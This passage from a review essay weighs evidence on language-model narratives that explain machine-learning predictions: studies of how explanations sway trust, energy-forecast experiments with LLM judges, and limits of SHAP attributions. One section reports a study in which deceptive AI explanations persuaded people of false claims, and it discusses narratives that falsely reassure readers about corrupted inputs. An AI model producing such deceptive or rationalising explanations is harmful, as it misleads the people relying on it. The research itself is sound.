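| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Without sources, agreement rose more for right answers than for wrong ones, so participants were slightly more accurate overall. With sources, adding an explanation made them slightly less accurate. People agreed with many wrong answers even without an explanation or sources, because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong.

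When people were given an explanation without sources, they rated the justification for right answers at 5.52 out of 7 and for wrong answers at 5.51, so their ratings did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. An explanation also made them more confident when the answer was wrong, and the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question, which dialogue systems depend on, fell from 65% to 28%.

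Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. According to the one about Brazil, more than two-thirds of South Americans live there, but the populations it gave were about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is roughly half. Participants agreed with the wrong answer in 69.7% of cases when the explanation contradicted itself and in 83.3% when it was consistent.

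That is a sizeable difference, but Kim and colleagues did not create the contradictions on purpose. The contradictions occurred in three questions, and people may have been more doubtful about those answers anyway. A firmer test would compare two versions of the same explanation, one with a contradiction and one without. Seven in ten people still agreed with an answer that the text refuted. In their comments, 19 participants said they disagreed with Theta because of contradictions, so people who notice a contradiction do take it into account.

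Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, studied explanations that argue for a false conclusion. Their 589 participants rated the truth of 20 news headlines or trivia statements, received feedback from an AI and could then revise their ratings. Some participants received only a label of true or false, while others received feedback that included an explanation. Each participant received both honest and deceptive feedback.

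Deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. For headlines, they also increased belief in false claims and reduced belief in true ones more than a wrong label alone did. Participants' reflective thinking and trust in AI did not necessarily change this. Participants found explanations less credible when the reasons did not logically support the conclusion, which fits the result about contradictions.

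Danry and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imagined text that blames vaccine production for climate change. The text correctly names two processes that manufacturers use, but there is no evidence that these cause significant emissions. A reader who looked up the technical terms would find that they are real and might then believe the rest. This text, too, makes an argument about the world and does not come from an explanation algorithm.

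### How far this applies to narratives

The experiments with false explanations suggest that people are bad at recognising them. But Kim and colleagues and Danry and colleagues used texts that were wrong because their conclusion was wrong. A narrative can be wrong about the model even when the prediction is right, and the reverse can happen as well:

| | The prediction is right | The prediction is wrong |
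|---|---|---|
| **The narrative is faithful to the model** | The reader can accept the prediction for the right reasons | An odd reason may warn the reader |
| **The narrative is unfaithful to the model** | The reader accepts the prediction but learns something false about the model | A sensible reason may hide the warning |

Evidence from arguments for wrong answers is most relevant to the bottom right cell. If a loan model refuses a good applicant because of a strange pattern in its data, and the narrative replaces that pattern with a plausible reason, the loan officer is much like someone reading a good argument for a wrong answer, and will probably be more inclined to accept the refusal.

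In the bottom left cell, where the prediction is correct but the explanation is wrong, accepting the prediction is the correct decision, so measures of reliance would not show any harm. The harm comes later, for example when an applicant pays off a debt that had hardly affected her score. Truss and colleagues cite earlier work in which wrong explanations for correct advice taught people faulty reasoning that they kept using. Detecting this requires testing readers' understanding, for example by asking them what the model would do if the application changed.

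The results apply most directly to the assumptions in a narrative, which come from the same source as the GPT-4 analyses in Li and colleagues' study. Readers may also mistake such reasons for a description of the model. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, nine of 16 people thought at least some of ChatGPT's explanations described how it had reached its answer, although the explanations only argued that the answer was right.

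Professional knowledge could make errors in an explanation easier or harder to notice. Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people couldn't answer, while a loan officer knows a lot about loans and may spot a silly reason. But when a language model replaces a surprising effect with a conventional one, the error fits what she already believes.

The result about contradictions probably applies less well, because it depends on readers having both conflicting statements in front of them. A narrative that reverses the effect of an applicant's savings contradicts the SHAP table, not another statement in the narrative. The Coherence Agent in He and Martens's system edits for style, which could make matters worse by removing an awkward passage that would have made a reader suspicious.

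A fairly simple experiment could test this. Researchers would show two groups of readers the same right and wrong predictions, giving one group faithful narratives and the other narratives with one effect reversed. They would then measure overreliance, underreliance and how well each group predicts the model's behaviour. None of the experiments described here did this.

Such an experiment should also vary whether readers can see the SHAP table. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the sources were links to mostly accurate outside pages, and they reduced agreement with wrong answers. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one link were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who opened none, although more careful people may have clicked more. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. If a system shows the SHAP table only after readers click a button, many will probably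 never compare it with the prose.

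## Rated quality and usefulness in an energy-forecasting experiment

A group based mainly at the University of Göttingen ran two studies of electricity forecasts to test whether narratives with higher scores are more useful, as researchers who score them tend to assume. The first study measured what raises the scores, and the second measured whether the texts help a reader complete a task. Both used LLM judges instead of people.

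### What raised the scores

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *From XAI to Stories*, generated 660 texts about forecasts for one household near Paris. Each forecast gives the household's electricity consumption for one week, in kilowatt-hours (kWh). The inputs are the totals for the previous seven weeks, the week of the year and the number of public holidays. The researchers varied four things:

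- **Forecasting model:** XGBoost, a random forest, a neural network, or SARIMAX, a classical statistical model with coefficients that a statistician can read
- **Attribution in the prompt:** SHAP values, LIME scores or none
- **Language model:** GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 or the much smaller Llama 3 8B
- **Prompt:** eight versions, from a plain instruction to one that merges seven drafts

The experiment did not use attribution with SARIMAX. It also did not give DeepSeek-R1 the two prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning, because that model reasons step by step by default. This left 220 combinations for each of three test weeks.

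GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 graded every text from 1 to 5 on accuracy, relevance to a lay reader, relevance to an expert, and helpfulness. Helpfulness here means how well a lay reader can tell from the text how close the forecast will be. The score takes account of a judge's uncertainty between grades:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{5} i \cdot P(i)$$

P(i) is the probability the judge assigns to grade i. If the judge assigns a probability of 0.3 to grade 4 and 0.7 to grade 5, the score is 4.7.

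The last four columns of the next table show how much of the variation in scores is associated with each factor. The bottom two rows leave out SARIMAX.

| Factor | Lowest average | Highest average | Accuracy | Lay relevance | Expert relevance | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 3.90 (Llama) | 4.66 (DeepSeek-R1) | 20% | 25% | 50% | 38% |
| Prompt | 4.01 (two prompts) | 4.44 (seven drafts merged) | 14% | 12% | 4% | 8% |
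| Forecasting model | 4.19 (neural network) | 4.38 (XGBoost) | 0% | 12% | 2% | 2% |
| Attribution | 4.24 (none) | 4.28 (SHAP, LIME) | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |

The choice of language model mattered most, and DeepSeek-R1 scored highest. It was also one of the two judges, so some of its lead may be due to self-preference. Averaging its grades with GPT-4's reduces any such bias but doesn't remove it.

The paper also concludes that asking for step-by-step reasoning lowers scores, but its averages for the two prompts that do this exclude DeepSeek-R1, the highest-scoring model. The published figures imply that GPT-4o and Llama together averaged about 4.10 on the other six prompts, compared with 4.17 with step-by-step reasoning alone and 4.01 when the prompt also contained worked examples. The examples are therefore more likely to have lowered the scores. Adding them to the plain prompt reduced accuracy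 from 4.70 to 4.33, much as hand-written examples did in Explingo.

Texts about weaker forecasting models scored lower, mainly on lay relevance. This may have little to do with how well the texts explain the forecasts. The prompt included each model's past errors, and the lay scale gives its top mark to a text that helps the reader understand and trust the forecast, so a text could lose marks for accurately describing a poor model.

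SARIMAX scored lowest when no model had an attribution (4.10, against 4.39 for XGBoost), which Lukassen and colleagues call an interpretability paradox. But the SARIMAX prompt also contained a full statistical summary with standard errors and diagnostics, which is hard to explain to a lay reader in 200 words.

### Scores without any attribution

Earlier studies of narratives had rarely included texts written without an attribution, so this comparison is the most informative part of the study:

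| Attribution in the prompt | Accuracy | Lay relevance | Expert relevance | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 4.53 | 4.32 | 3.97 | 4.30 |
| LIME | 4.57 | 4.31 | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| None | 4.49 | 4.31 | 3.78 | 4.38 |

Only the difference in expert relevance is statistically significant. Lukassen and colleagues infer that the language model's ability matters more than the explanation method. This holds for the scores, but the rating scales were unlikely to show a large benefit from an attribution even if there was one.

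For the accuracy scale, the judges are instructed to check only the information in the prompt and not to penalise omissions. A text written without SHAP values can't get the sign of one wrong, so it has fewer ways to lose marks. Its prompt still listed recent consumption and the time of year, which is enough to write a plausible explanation of a high forecast. The lay scale measures whether the text helps the reader understand why the model made the forecast, but not whether the stated reasons match how the model produced it, so a good guess about household electricity can score as well as an explanation of the model.

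The averages do hide one exception. DeepSeek-R1's score for lay relevance rose from 4.61 without an attribution to 4.84 with SHAP values.

The 660 texts also describe forecasts for only three weeks, which the researchers chose so that XGBoost had the smallest error and the neural network the largest. The statistical tests treat each text as a separate observation, so they make the results look more certain than three weeks of forecasts can justify.

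### Five tasks for two language models

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) then tested what readers can do with such texts. They used the XGBoost model, SHAP values and the plain prompt. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote 60 narratives, one per test week.

The same two language models then stood in for lay readers. A judge received the forecast and its inputs, usually with the SHAP table and the model's past error figures, and either did or didn't receive a narrative. It answered a question and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. Each judge read narratives by both writers. The five experiments produced 2,730 judgments:

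| Experiment | Task | Correct without a narrative | Correct with a narrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error size | Guess how far off the forecast is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Placebo text | The same | 45.0% | 47.9% (45.8% with another week's narrative) |
| Changed inputs | Predict how the forecast will move | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Learning from examples | Guess the error after seeing five earlier weeks | 36.4% | 40.5% |
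| Unusual inputs | Recognise corrupted inputs | 30.0% | 15.0% |

The differences in the first four rows are not statistically significant. The drop in the last row is.

### Guessing the size of an error

In the first experiment, judges chose between four sizes of error: small (under 5%), medium (5% to 15%), large (15% to 30%) and very large (30% or more). They were right 35.8% of the time with only the inputs, 38.3% with the SHAP table added, and 39.2% with the past error figures added instead. Their accuracy was 41.7% with both, and fell to 39.2% when the narrative was added.

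That small drop comes from replies whose confidence rating software couldn't read, all of which counted as wrong. There were 38 among the 240 replies with a narrative and 13 among the 120 without. Of the remaining replies, 46.5% were right with a narrative and 46.7% without.

The task was a poor fit for these judges. Always answering "medium" would have been correct for 29 of the 60 weeks (48.3%), a higher accuracy than any condition reached in the first two experiments. The past error figures support that answer, because the average error of 20.55 kWh is about 12% of a typical week's consumption. But the judges were instructed in the prompt not to default to a safe middle answer.

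The placebo experiment repeated the task with the SHAP table and error figures always present. Some judgments came with the narrative for the week in question, and others came with a narrative for a different week. Neither kind of narrative changed accuracy significantly.

The first experiment gives little support to the claim in the paper's abstract that narratives inflate confidence through the presence of text, not its content. Average confidence rose from 3.33 with only the inputs to 3.81 with the SHAP table and error figures, before any narrative appeared. The narrative raised it to 3.92, but this further increase isn't significant (p = 0.62).

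In the placebo experiment, average confidence rose significantly, from 3.81 without a narrative to 3.95 with the correct one. All of the increase came from DeepSeek-R1, whose average rose from 3.62 to 3.90, while GPT-4o's stayed at 4.00. With another week's narrative, the overall average was 3.90, an increase that narrowly missed significance. Narratives had no significant effect on average confidence in the other three experiments.

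A narrative for another week isn't empty text either. The writers' prompt asked them to explain how much confidence the forecast deserves and gave the same error figures every time. In the paper's sample, GPT-4o calls the forecast of 175.44 kWh reasonably trustworthy and suggests a margin of 25 kWh. Much the same advice could appear in the narrative for any week, so a judge may have become more confident because the text recommended it. A better placebo would leave out everything about reliability. (The household actually used 208.20 kWh that week, so the forecast missed by almost 33 kWh.)

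### Changed inputs and worked examples

The third experiment comes closest to testing whether a narrative helps someone understand the model. For each week, the researchers changed the three features with the largest SHAP values. They raised or lowered past consumption by 25%, moved the week of the year by up to 13 weeks, or added two public holidays. They reran XGBoost, and the judges had to predict whether the forecast would rise, fall or stay within 5% of the original.

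Both judges did slightly better when they had the narrative for the original forecast. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 46.7% to 54.2% and DeepSeek-R1's from 60.0% to 61.7%. Their confidence also seemed to track accuracy more closely. With a narrative, 24% of answers were right at a confidence of 3, 63% at 4 and 71% at 5. Without one, the figures were 41%, 56% and 56%. These results suggest that the narratives helped, but they don't establish it.

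Lukassen and colleagues suggest that the narrative added little because it mostly paraphrased the SHAP table. The table is also a limited guide to what happens when an input changes.

The fourth experiment tested whether narratives helped a judge learn to predict forecast errors. The judge saw the five preceding weeks with their forecasts, actual consumption and error sizes, with or without narratives. It then guessed the error size for the next week, which never came with a narrative. With narratives, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose from 30.9% to 40.0%, while GPT-4o's fell from 41.8% to 40.9%. Because the examples for one week overlapped with those for the next, the 55 weeks tested provide less evidence than 55 independent tests would.

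### False reassurance on unusual inputs

For the last experiment, the researchers corrupted the past consumption figures for all 60 weeks. For cold-season weeks, they set the previous week's consumption to about 51 kWh, 20% below the lowest value in the data. For warm-season weeks, they set it to about 328 kWh, 20% above the highest. Figures for earlier weeks tapered off by up to 30%. The researchers then ran XGBoost on these inputs, computed new SHAP values and had the language models write new narratives. Judges had to label each forecast reliable or unreliable, and their prompt defined "unreliable" as having unusual inputs.

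An accurate narrative can reassure a reader here because SHAP takes the inputs as given. None of its values shows whether the inputs are credible. Take the week of 9 November 2009. The household had used 185 kWh the week before, but the corrupted data put this at about 51. A narrative for the corrupted version could run like this (the text is invented):

> Consumption in recent weeks has been very low, which pulls the forecast below the usual 177 kWh. The time of year pushes it up a little. The model explains about 69% of the variation between weeks, so you can reasonably trust this forecast to within about 25 kWh.

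If the first two sentences match the SHAP table, the narrative would pass a check of its ranks, signs and values. The performance figures in the third sentence are real, but the model achieved them on normal inputs. The text gives an ordinary reason for a strange forecast, so the reader has less reason to suspect a broken meter.

Lukassen and colleagues call this rationalisation and offer it as a hypothesis. They had thought a language model might detect the odd figures from its background knowledge of how heating affects winter consumption. They state that the narratives presented the attributions as sensible, but don't report how many mentioned anything unusual. The writers' prompt asked only why the model made the forecast and how far to trust it.

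Most of the lost detection came from DeepSeek-R1:

| Share of correct answers | Without a narrative | With a narrative |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, normal inputs | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, corrupted inputs | 55.0% | 29.2% |
| GPT-4o, normal inputs | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, corrupted inputs | 5.0% | 0.8% |

GPT-4o called almost every forecast reliable with or without a narrative, so it already detected few corrupted inputs and narratives could not lower that number much. DeepSeek-R1 answered "reliable" more often for both normal and corrupted inputs when it had a narrative. In the paper's statistical model, narratives multiplied the odds of that answer by about 3.3 for normal inputs and 3.1 for corrupted ones.

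The similar factors suggest that the narratives made the judges more trusting in general. The usual advice to trust the forecast could have had the same effect. The rationalisation hypothesis would instead predict that narratives about corrupted inputs were especially good at hiding a problem. Pairing corrupted inputs with narratives from normal weeks would help separate the two explanations.

This does more harm when corrupted inputs are common. With equal numbers of normal and corrupted weeks, the narratives lowered overall accuracy from 62.5% to 56.7%. If fewer than about 18% of inputs were corrupted, the narratives would raise accuracy at the same error rates, because the reduction in false alarms would outweigh the extra missed corruptions. But missing a broken meter usually does more harm than checking one that works, so decisions could still get worse even if accuracy rose.

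The judges' confidence ratings did not indicate when their answers on corrupted inputs were wrong. When they rated their confidence at 4 on these inputs, only 17% of their answers were right without a narrative and 10% with one.

### Usefulness to whom, and for what

Lukassen and colleagues call their overall result the *quality-usefulness gap*, meaning that a text can score well on quality without being useful. They acknowledge that language models differ from human readers, and expect the gap to be larger for people, who are more easily swayed by fluent writing.

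The experiment could just as well understate the benefit of narratives to people as overstate it. Narratives are meant for people who struggle to read a SHAP table, but GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 can read one without help, even when the prompt tells them they have a limited background in machine learning. In the credit survey by Martens and colleagues, people answered one question about the model's reasoning far more accurately with a narrative than with a SHAP plot. The energy experiments don't contradict that result, because none of their readers needed a narrative to understand the SHAP table.

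Lukassen and colleagues also tested narratives only as an addition to the SHAP table. In every direct comparison, the judges had the table in both conditions, and only one condition included the narrative. The researchers deliberately left out text-only conditions because a narrative repeats the SHAP values and error figures, and so would have leaked them into a condition meant to lack them. This design is sensible for measuring what the prose adds to the table, but a designer who wants to replace the table with prose would need a text-only comparison.

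In three of the five experiments, the judges had to estimate the size of the forecast's error. Even a perfect explanation might not help them do this, because an attribution shows how the model arrived at a forecast, not how far the forecast is from the truth. The paper classes the first experiment as a test of simulatability, but the judges had to predict what the model would do only in the experiment with changed inputs.

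The four results without a significant difference don't show that narratives have no effect. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect, and 2 means the odds of a right answer double. The 95% intervals run from 0.47 to 1.48 for error size, 0.79 to 2.37 for changed inputs and 0.75 to 4.61 for learning from examples. All three include both a useful benefit and some harm. The researchers counted an effect as negligible only if 95% of the probability lay between odds ratios of 0.84 and 1.20. In these four experiments, the figure for narratives was between 13% and 35%.

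The link to quality scores is also indirect, because the follow-up assumes that its narratives are as good as those in the factorial study and reports no new scores for them. It compares having a narrative with having none, rather than comparing narratives with high and low ratings.

The paper's secondary analyses include one better comparison. DeepSeek-R1's texts scored 4.66 in the first study and GPT-4o's scored 4.29, but which model wrote the narratives made no significant difference to accuracy in any of the first four experiments. In the first two, accuracy was slightly higher with GPT-4o's narratives. This fits the claim that the scores don't predict usefulness, although the comparison covers only two models and the intervals are again wide.

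Few studies have asked people the same question. Truss and colleagues note that human evaluations in this field mostly cover explanation quality, ease of use or summary accuracy. Spillner and colleagues' experiment with bogus explanations came close to asking it, but was too small to answer it conclusively.

### Proposed remedies

Lukassen and colleagues make four proposals. They tested none of them:

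- **Tests with tasks:** developers should report how well readers complete a task alongside the quality scores.
- **Tests on unusual inputs:** developers should try corrupted or extreme cases before release, since a narrative that does no harm on average may still do harm there.
- **A separate warning:** software should compare the inputs with the training data and show any warning before the narrative, where fluent prose can't smooth it over.
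- **More active reading:** the system could require readers to think for themselves, present a counterargument or show uncertainty more clearly.

The separate warning is the easiest to justify from these results. In every corrupted week, the previous week's consumption was about 20% outside the range of the data, so a simple range check would probably have caught all 60, whereas DeepSeek-R1 caught 55% at best. Gradual changes would be harder to detect because each figure could look normal on its own. It is unknown whether readers would heed the warning if they also read a confidently worded narrative.

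The evidence that more active reading helps is weaker. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, messages comparing the explanation with people's own reasons made little difference to overreliance.

It would be easier to change the writers' prompt. The judges' prompt included a question about whether the inputs looked normal for the season, but the writers' prompt did not. Adding that question, and removing the general performance figures when the range check fails, would show whether the language models couldn't recognise the corrupted data or had no instruction to mention it.

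## When the attribution itself misdescribes the model

In the energy experiments, a narrative about corrupted inputs could match its SHAP table and still falsely reassure the reader. A SHAP table can also mislead when the inputs are sound. In the repayment example, the score falls by 0.30, from 0.80 to 0.50, if the lender loses the information about savings. Savings have a SHAP value of only 0.20, so the sentence "Without savings the score would be 0.20 lower" would be wrong but still pass a check of its rank, sign and value.

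The SHAP value is smaller because it also counts the 0.10 that savings add when the job is unknown, even though the lender knows this applicant's job.

Most readers would also take the sentence to be about an applicant who has no savings, not one whose savings are unknown. The example so far doesn't fix that applicant's score. Suppose, then, that the lender has data on 130 people and the model scores them as follows (the numbers are invented):

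| Applicants | Number | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Steady job and savings | 10 | 0.80 |
| Steady job only | 10 | 0.20 |
| Savings only | 10 | 0.00 |
| Neither | 100 | 0.29 |

The averages are the same as before (0.50 for people with a job, 0.40 for people with savings and 0.30 for everybody), so the SHAP values are too. An applicant with a job and no savings scores 0.20, which is 0.60 lower than an applicant with both. The lender approves loans at 0.60 or more. A loan officer who subtracts the SHAP value for savings (0.20) from the applicant's score of 0.80 gets 0.60 and concludes that she would get the loan even without savings, but the model would score her 0.20 and refuse her.

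### "Because" and "would have"

Small changes in wording turn an attribution into a different claim:

| Sentence | Subject of the claim | Correct in the example? |
|---|---|---|
| Savings account for 0.20 of the 0.50 by which her score exceeds the average | How SHAP divides up the prediction | Yes |
| If the lender didn't know about her savings, her score would be 0.20 lower | The model with less information | No, 0.30 lower |
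| If she had no savings, her score would be 0.20 lower | The model with a changed input | No, 0.60 lower |
| Her savings make her more likely to repay | The applicant | SHAP values can't show this |

"Because" is vaguer than "would have", but it usually implies the same thing. Someone who reads that a score is high because of the applicant's savings will expect a lower score without them. Suppose another lender's model gives 0.80 to anyone who has a job or savings and 0.10 to everybody else. An applicant with both gets a positive SHAP value for each, yet without her savings she would still score 0.80, since the job alone is enough.

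The last sentence in the table goes further and makes a claim about the applicant, not just the model. Savings might raise the score only because careful people tend to save. An applicant who borrowed money from a relative to put in her account would then get a higher score without becoming more likely to repay. Prompts that ask for reasons encourage this mistake, because a reason such as "savings cover a missed payment" is about borrowers, not the model.

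### Different methods, different tables

SHAP is one of many attribution methods, and another method may produce a different table for the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use such methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. They cared about whether the methods agreed on the top features, their order and their signs. Nearly all ignored differences in the numbers, since LIME and SHAP use different scales.

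Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the k most important features that two lists T<sub>a</sub> and T<sub>b</sub> have in common:

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|T_a \cap T_b|}{k}$$

Stricter versions also require each shared feature to have the same rank, the same sign or both. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues drew on these measures for their own rank and sign agreement, which compare a text with a table rather than one table with another.

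The researchers applied LIME, SHAP and four methods based on gradients (how steeply a neural network's output changes as an input changes) to models for tables, text and images. The amount of disagreement varied a great deal:

- On a neural network that rates defendants as high or low risk from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for a number of defendants.
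- On a model that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words.
- On photographs divided into regions, LIME and SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 out of 1. Two gradient methods that rate single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

Disagreement tended to grow with the number of features, and it was about as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression, or stronger. Less strict measures can hide this disagreement. For example, in the data on defendants, the researchers compared the top five of seven features, and any two such lists share at least three.

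Some of this disagreement is legitimate because the methods measure different things. A gradient describes how the output responds to a tiny change in the input, while SHAP compares the case with the average. Both tables can be right, but treating either one as the only explanation is misleading.

In a separate study, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of explanations for the defendant model and said which they would rely on when the two disagreed. They chose SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that included it. A third of their reasons were that one method was better in general, for instance because its theory was stronger or its paper was newer. Another third were that one explanation fitted their intuition better, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

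The paper reports that 86% of responses came from participants who either used an arbitrary rule of thumb or did not know how to resolve a disagreement between explanations. This was 12 of the 14 participants who had met the problem at work. Seven had personal rules, five had no method, and the other two proposed measuring which explanation fitted the model better.

Choosing by intuition is the most worrying habit here. Language models sometimes replace a surprising effect with a familiar one when they write a narrative. A data scientist who picks the table that looks most sensible makes the same substitution before the narrative is written, so comparing the narrative with the table can't detect it.

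A typical narrative system computes a single table, so the reader never learns that another method would have given a different answer. One of the interviewed data scientists had seen one explanation in which a bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan and another in which it counted against refusal. A language model could write a convincing paragraph from either table, explaining the bankruptcy as a sign of past trouble with debt or as something that cleared the applicant's old debts and left her more money for repayments. Someone comparing the two charts can see that they differ, but a reader given only one paragraph has no reason to ask for another.

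A system could compute several attributions and narrate only the points on which they agree, or say that they differ about the bankruptcy. *TalkToModel* instead scores several attributions against the model and uses the best. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains the model being explained so that explanation methods agree more on it, and lets the developer choose how much agreement to aim for. More agreement would make narratives more consistent but not necessarily true, since two methods can agree and both mislead.

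### The impossibility theorem

If the methods disagree, one might hope to settle the matter by choosing the method with the best mathematical properties. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, show that two of the properties people like about SHAP don't help with questions about changed inputs. Their main theorem has four conditions:

1. The attribution method is *complete*, which means that its values add up to the prediction minus the average output over a set of comparison cases (the baseline).
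2. The method is *linear*. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature's value depends only on its own function.
3. The feature in question is continuous, like income, and the baseline includes cases outside the range of values that the user is asking about.
4. The explained model may be any member of a rich family of functions. The family has to include models that behave in any chosen way inside that range and consist of straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size qualify.

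SHAP meets the first two conditions. Now suppose a loan officer wants to know from the SHAP values alone whether a somewhat higher income would raise or lower the applicant's score. Let *specificity* be the probability that she correctly answers "raise", taking the worst case among the models for which that is the right answer. Let *sensitivity* be the same for "lower". Whatever rule she uses to read the table,

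$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss already reaches this limit, with 0.5 for both. So without further knowledge about the model, she has no guarantee of doing better than a coin toss.

The proof relies on SHAP's use of a baseline. If someone changed only how a model scores people earning $10,000 or $200,000, and left it the same for incomes near the applicant's $48,000, her SHAP value would change even though a small raise would affect her score exactly as before. Similarly, two models can have the same SHAP value even if a raise would increase her score in one and lower it in the other.

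The theorem doesn't cover the repayment example, because a yes/no feature has no range of nearby values. But the same thing can happen there. Here are the lender's model (A) and an invented rival (B), applied to the same 130 people:

| Applicants | Number | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady job and savings | 10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Steady job only | 10 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Savings only | 10 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
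| Neither | 100 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

With Model B, people with a job average 0.85, people with savings average 0.75, and the base value is again 0.30. The SHAP value of savings is therefore

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.75 - 0.30) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.80 - 0.85) = 0.225 - 0.025 = 0.20$$

The job gets 0.30, so both models have the same prediction, base value and SHAP table. A language model would therefore receive the same prompt for either one. But if the applicant lost her savings, she would be refused the loan under Model A, while her score would rise to 0.90 under Model B.

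A positive SHAP value therefore doesn't guarantee that increasing the feature raises the output, and a value of zero doesn't guarantee that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of cancer trials that treated eligibility rules with Shapley values near zero as having no effect on survival.

Worst cases could be rare, so they also looked at averages. For a simple family of curves with one random coefficient, the sign of the attribution disagreed with the direction of the curve between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained neural networks on eight public datasets, moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the real outputs. In almost all the experiments, SHAP was close to random guessing at identifying which direction raised the output and whether the feature mattered. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but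 no method clearly beat guessing on images.

The theorem doesn't show that SHAP values are miscalculated or always uninformative. If the explained model is linear, the common methods recover its behaviour exactly, and a trained model may have other structure that makes its attributions more reliable than the worst case. The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to random forests and XGBoost, the models most narrative systems explain, because their output changes in steps rather than along straight-line pieces. Many small steps can come close to a straight line, so this is a weak defence of SHAP. However, the experiments used only neural networks and don't show how often SHAP misleads on trees.

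Two other papers do cover yes/no features. They call a feature irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal set of facts that fixes the prediction. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that exact Shapley values can be zero for a relevant feature and non-zero for an irrelevant one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of features, there are functions for which an irrelevant feature gets a larger value than a relevant one. Both papers establish that such cases exist, but the *Refutation* leaves their frequency to later work.

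### Features that go together

Correlated features cause trouble even for very simple models. Suppose a model looks only at the job, giving 0.80 to people who have one and 0.20 to people who don't. Half of the applicants have a job and half have savings, but 80% of those with savings also have a job. Knowing only that an applicant has savings therefore raises her expected score from 0.50 to 0.68. By Lundberg and Lee's definition, the SHAP value of savings for someone who has both is

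$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.68 - 0.50) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.80 - 0.80) = 0.09$$

The model never uses savings, yet a narrative would faithfully report that they helped and probably explain why.

Some SHAP software avoids this by filling in the unknown features with values from other applicants, whether or not the combination is realistic. In this example, savings then correctly get a value of zero. But the model may also have to score impossible applicants, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years in her current job, and the SHAP values will depend on those scores.

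*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions with one number per feature can fail on very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes giving each group a number instead. A narrative could likewise credit "her job and savings together". This would also have suited the original example, where much of the rise occurs only when an applicant has both.

### The narrower question that SHAP answers

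A defender of SHAP can accept all of this. SHAP divides the gap between one prediction and the average prediction among the features by a fixed and reasonable rule, and it does so correctly in the repayment example. What happens when an input changes is a different question, and whoever wrote "would have" in the narrative is at fault for implying that SHAP answers it.

This defence is sound but limited. The two questions also sometimes have the same answer. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is exactly the change in the output when that feature moves to its average. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) is highly critical of Shapley-based explanations but accepts their use in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation.

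Few people outside the field want to know how to divide the gap between a score and the average fairly among a model's inputs. A rejected applicant wants to know what to change, and a loan officer wants to know whether the score is well founded. Narratives are meant for these readers, and a language model writing natural prose will tend to use "because". A sentence that claims only what the method calculates has to mention the average, as in "Her score is 0.50 above the average, and the method credits 0.20 of that to her savings." Such a sentence is accurate but doesn't tell an applicant what to do.

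### Running the model again

The other option is to ask the explained model directly. Take the claim "If she had no savings, her score would be 0.20 lower."

1. Write down what the claim predicts. Here it is a score of 0.60, which means approval.
2. Copy the applicant's record and change savings from yes to no.
3. Run the explained model on the copy.
4. Compare the direction, the amount and the decision.

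| | Predicted | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score without savings | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Direction | Lower | Lower (right) | Higher (wrong) |
| Change | −0.20 | −0.60 (wrong) | +0.10 (wrong) |
| Decision | Approve | Refuse (wrong) | Approve (right) |

One extra run distinguishes two models that readers could not tell apart from the SHAP table. Pratama and Tseng recommend checking each narrative before anyone sees it and using a fixed template if a check fails. These checks compare the text only with the table, so they would pass the sentence for both models.

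A continuous feature needs more runs because its effect may vary with its value. If the effect appears in at least 5% of the feature's range, 45 runs at random values have a 90% chance of finding it. Checking ten features jointly takes far more runs, about 20,000 in an example by Bilodeau and colleagues. But narratives rarely mention more than a few features, and most of their claims concern one change at a time.

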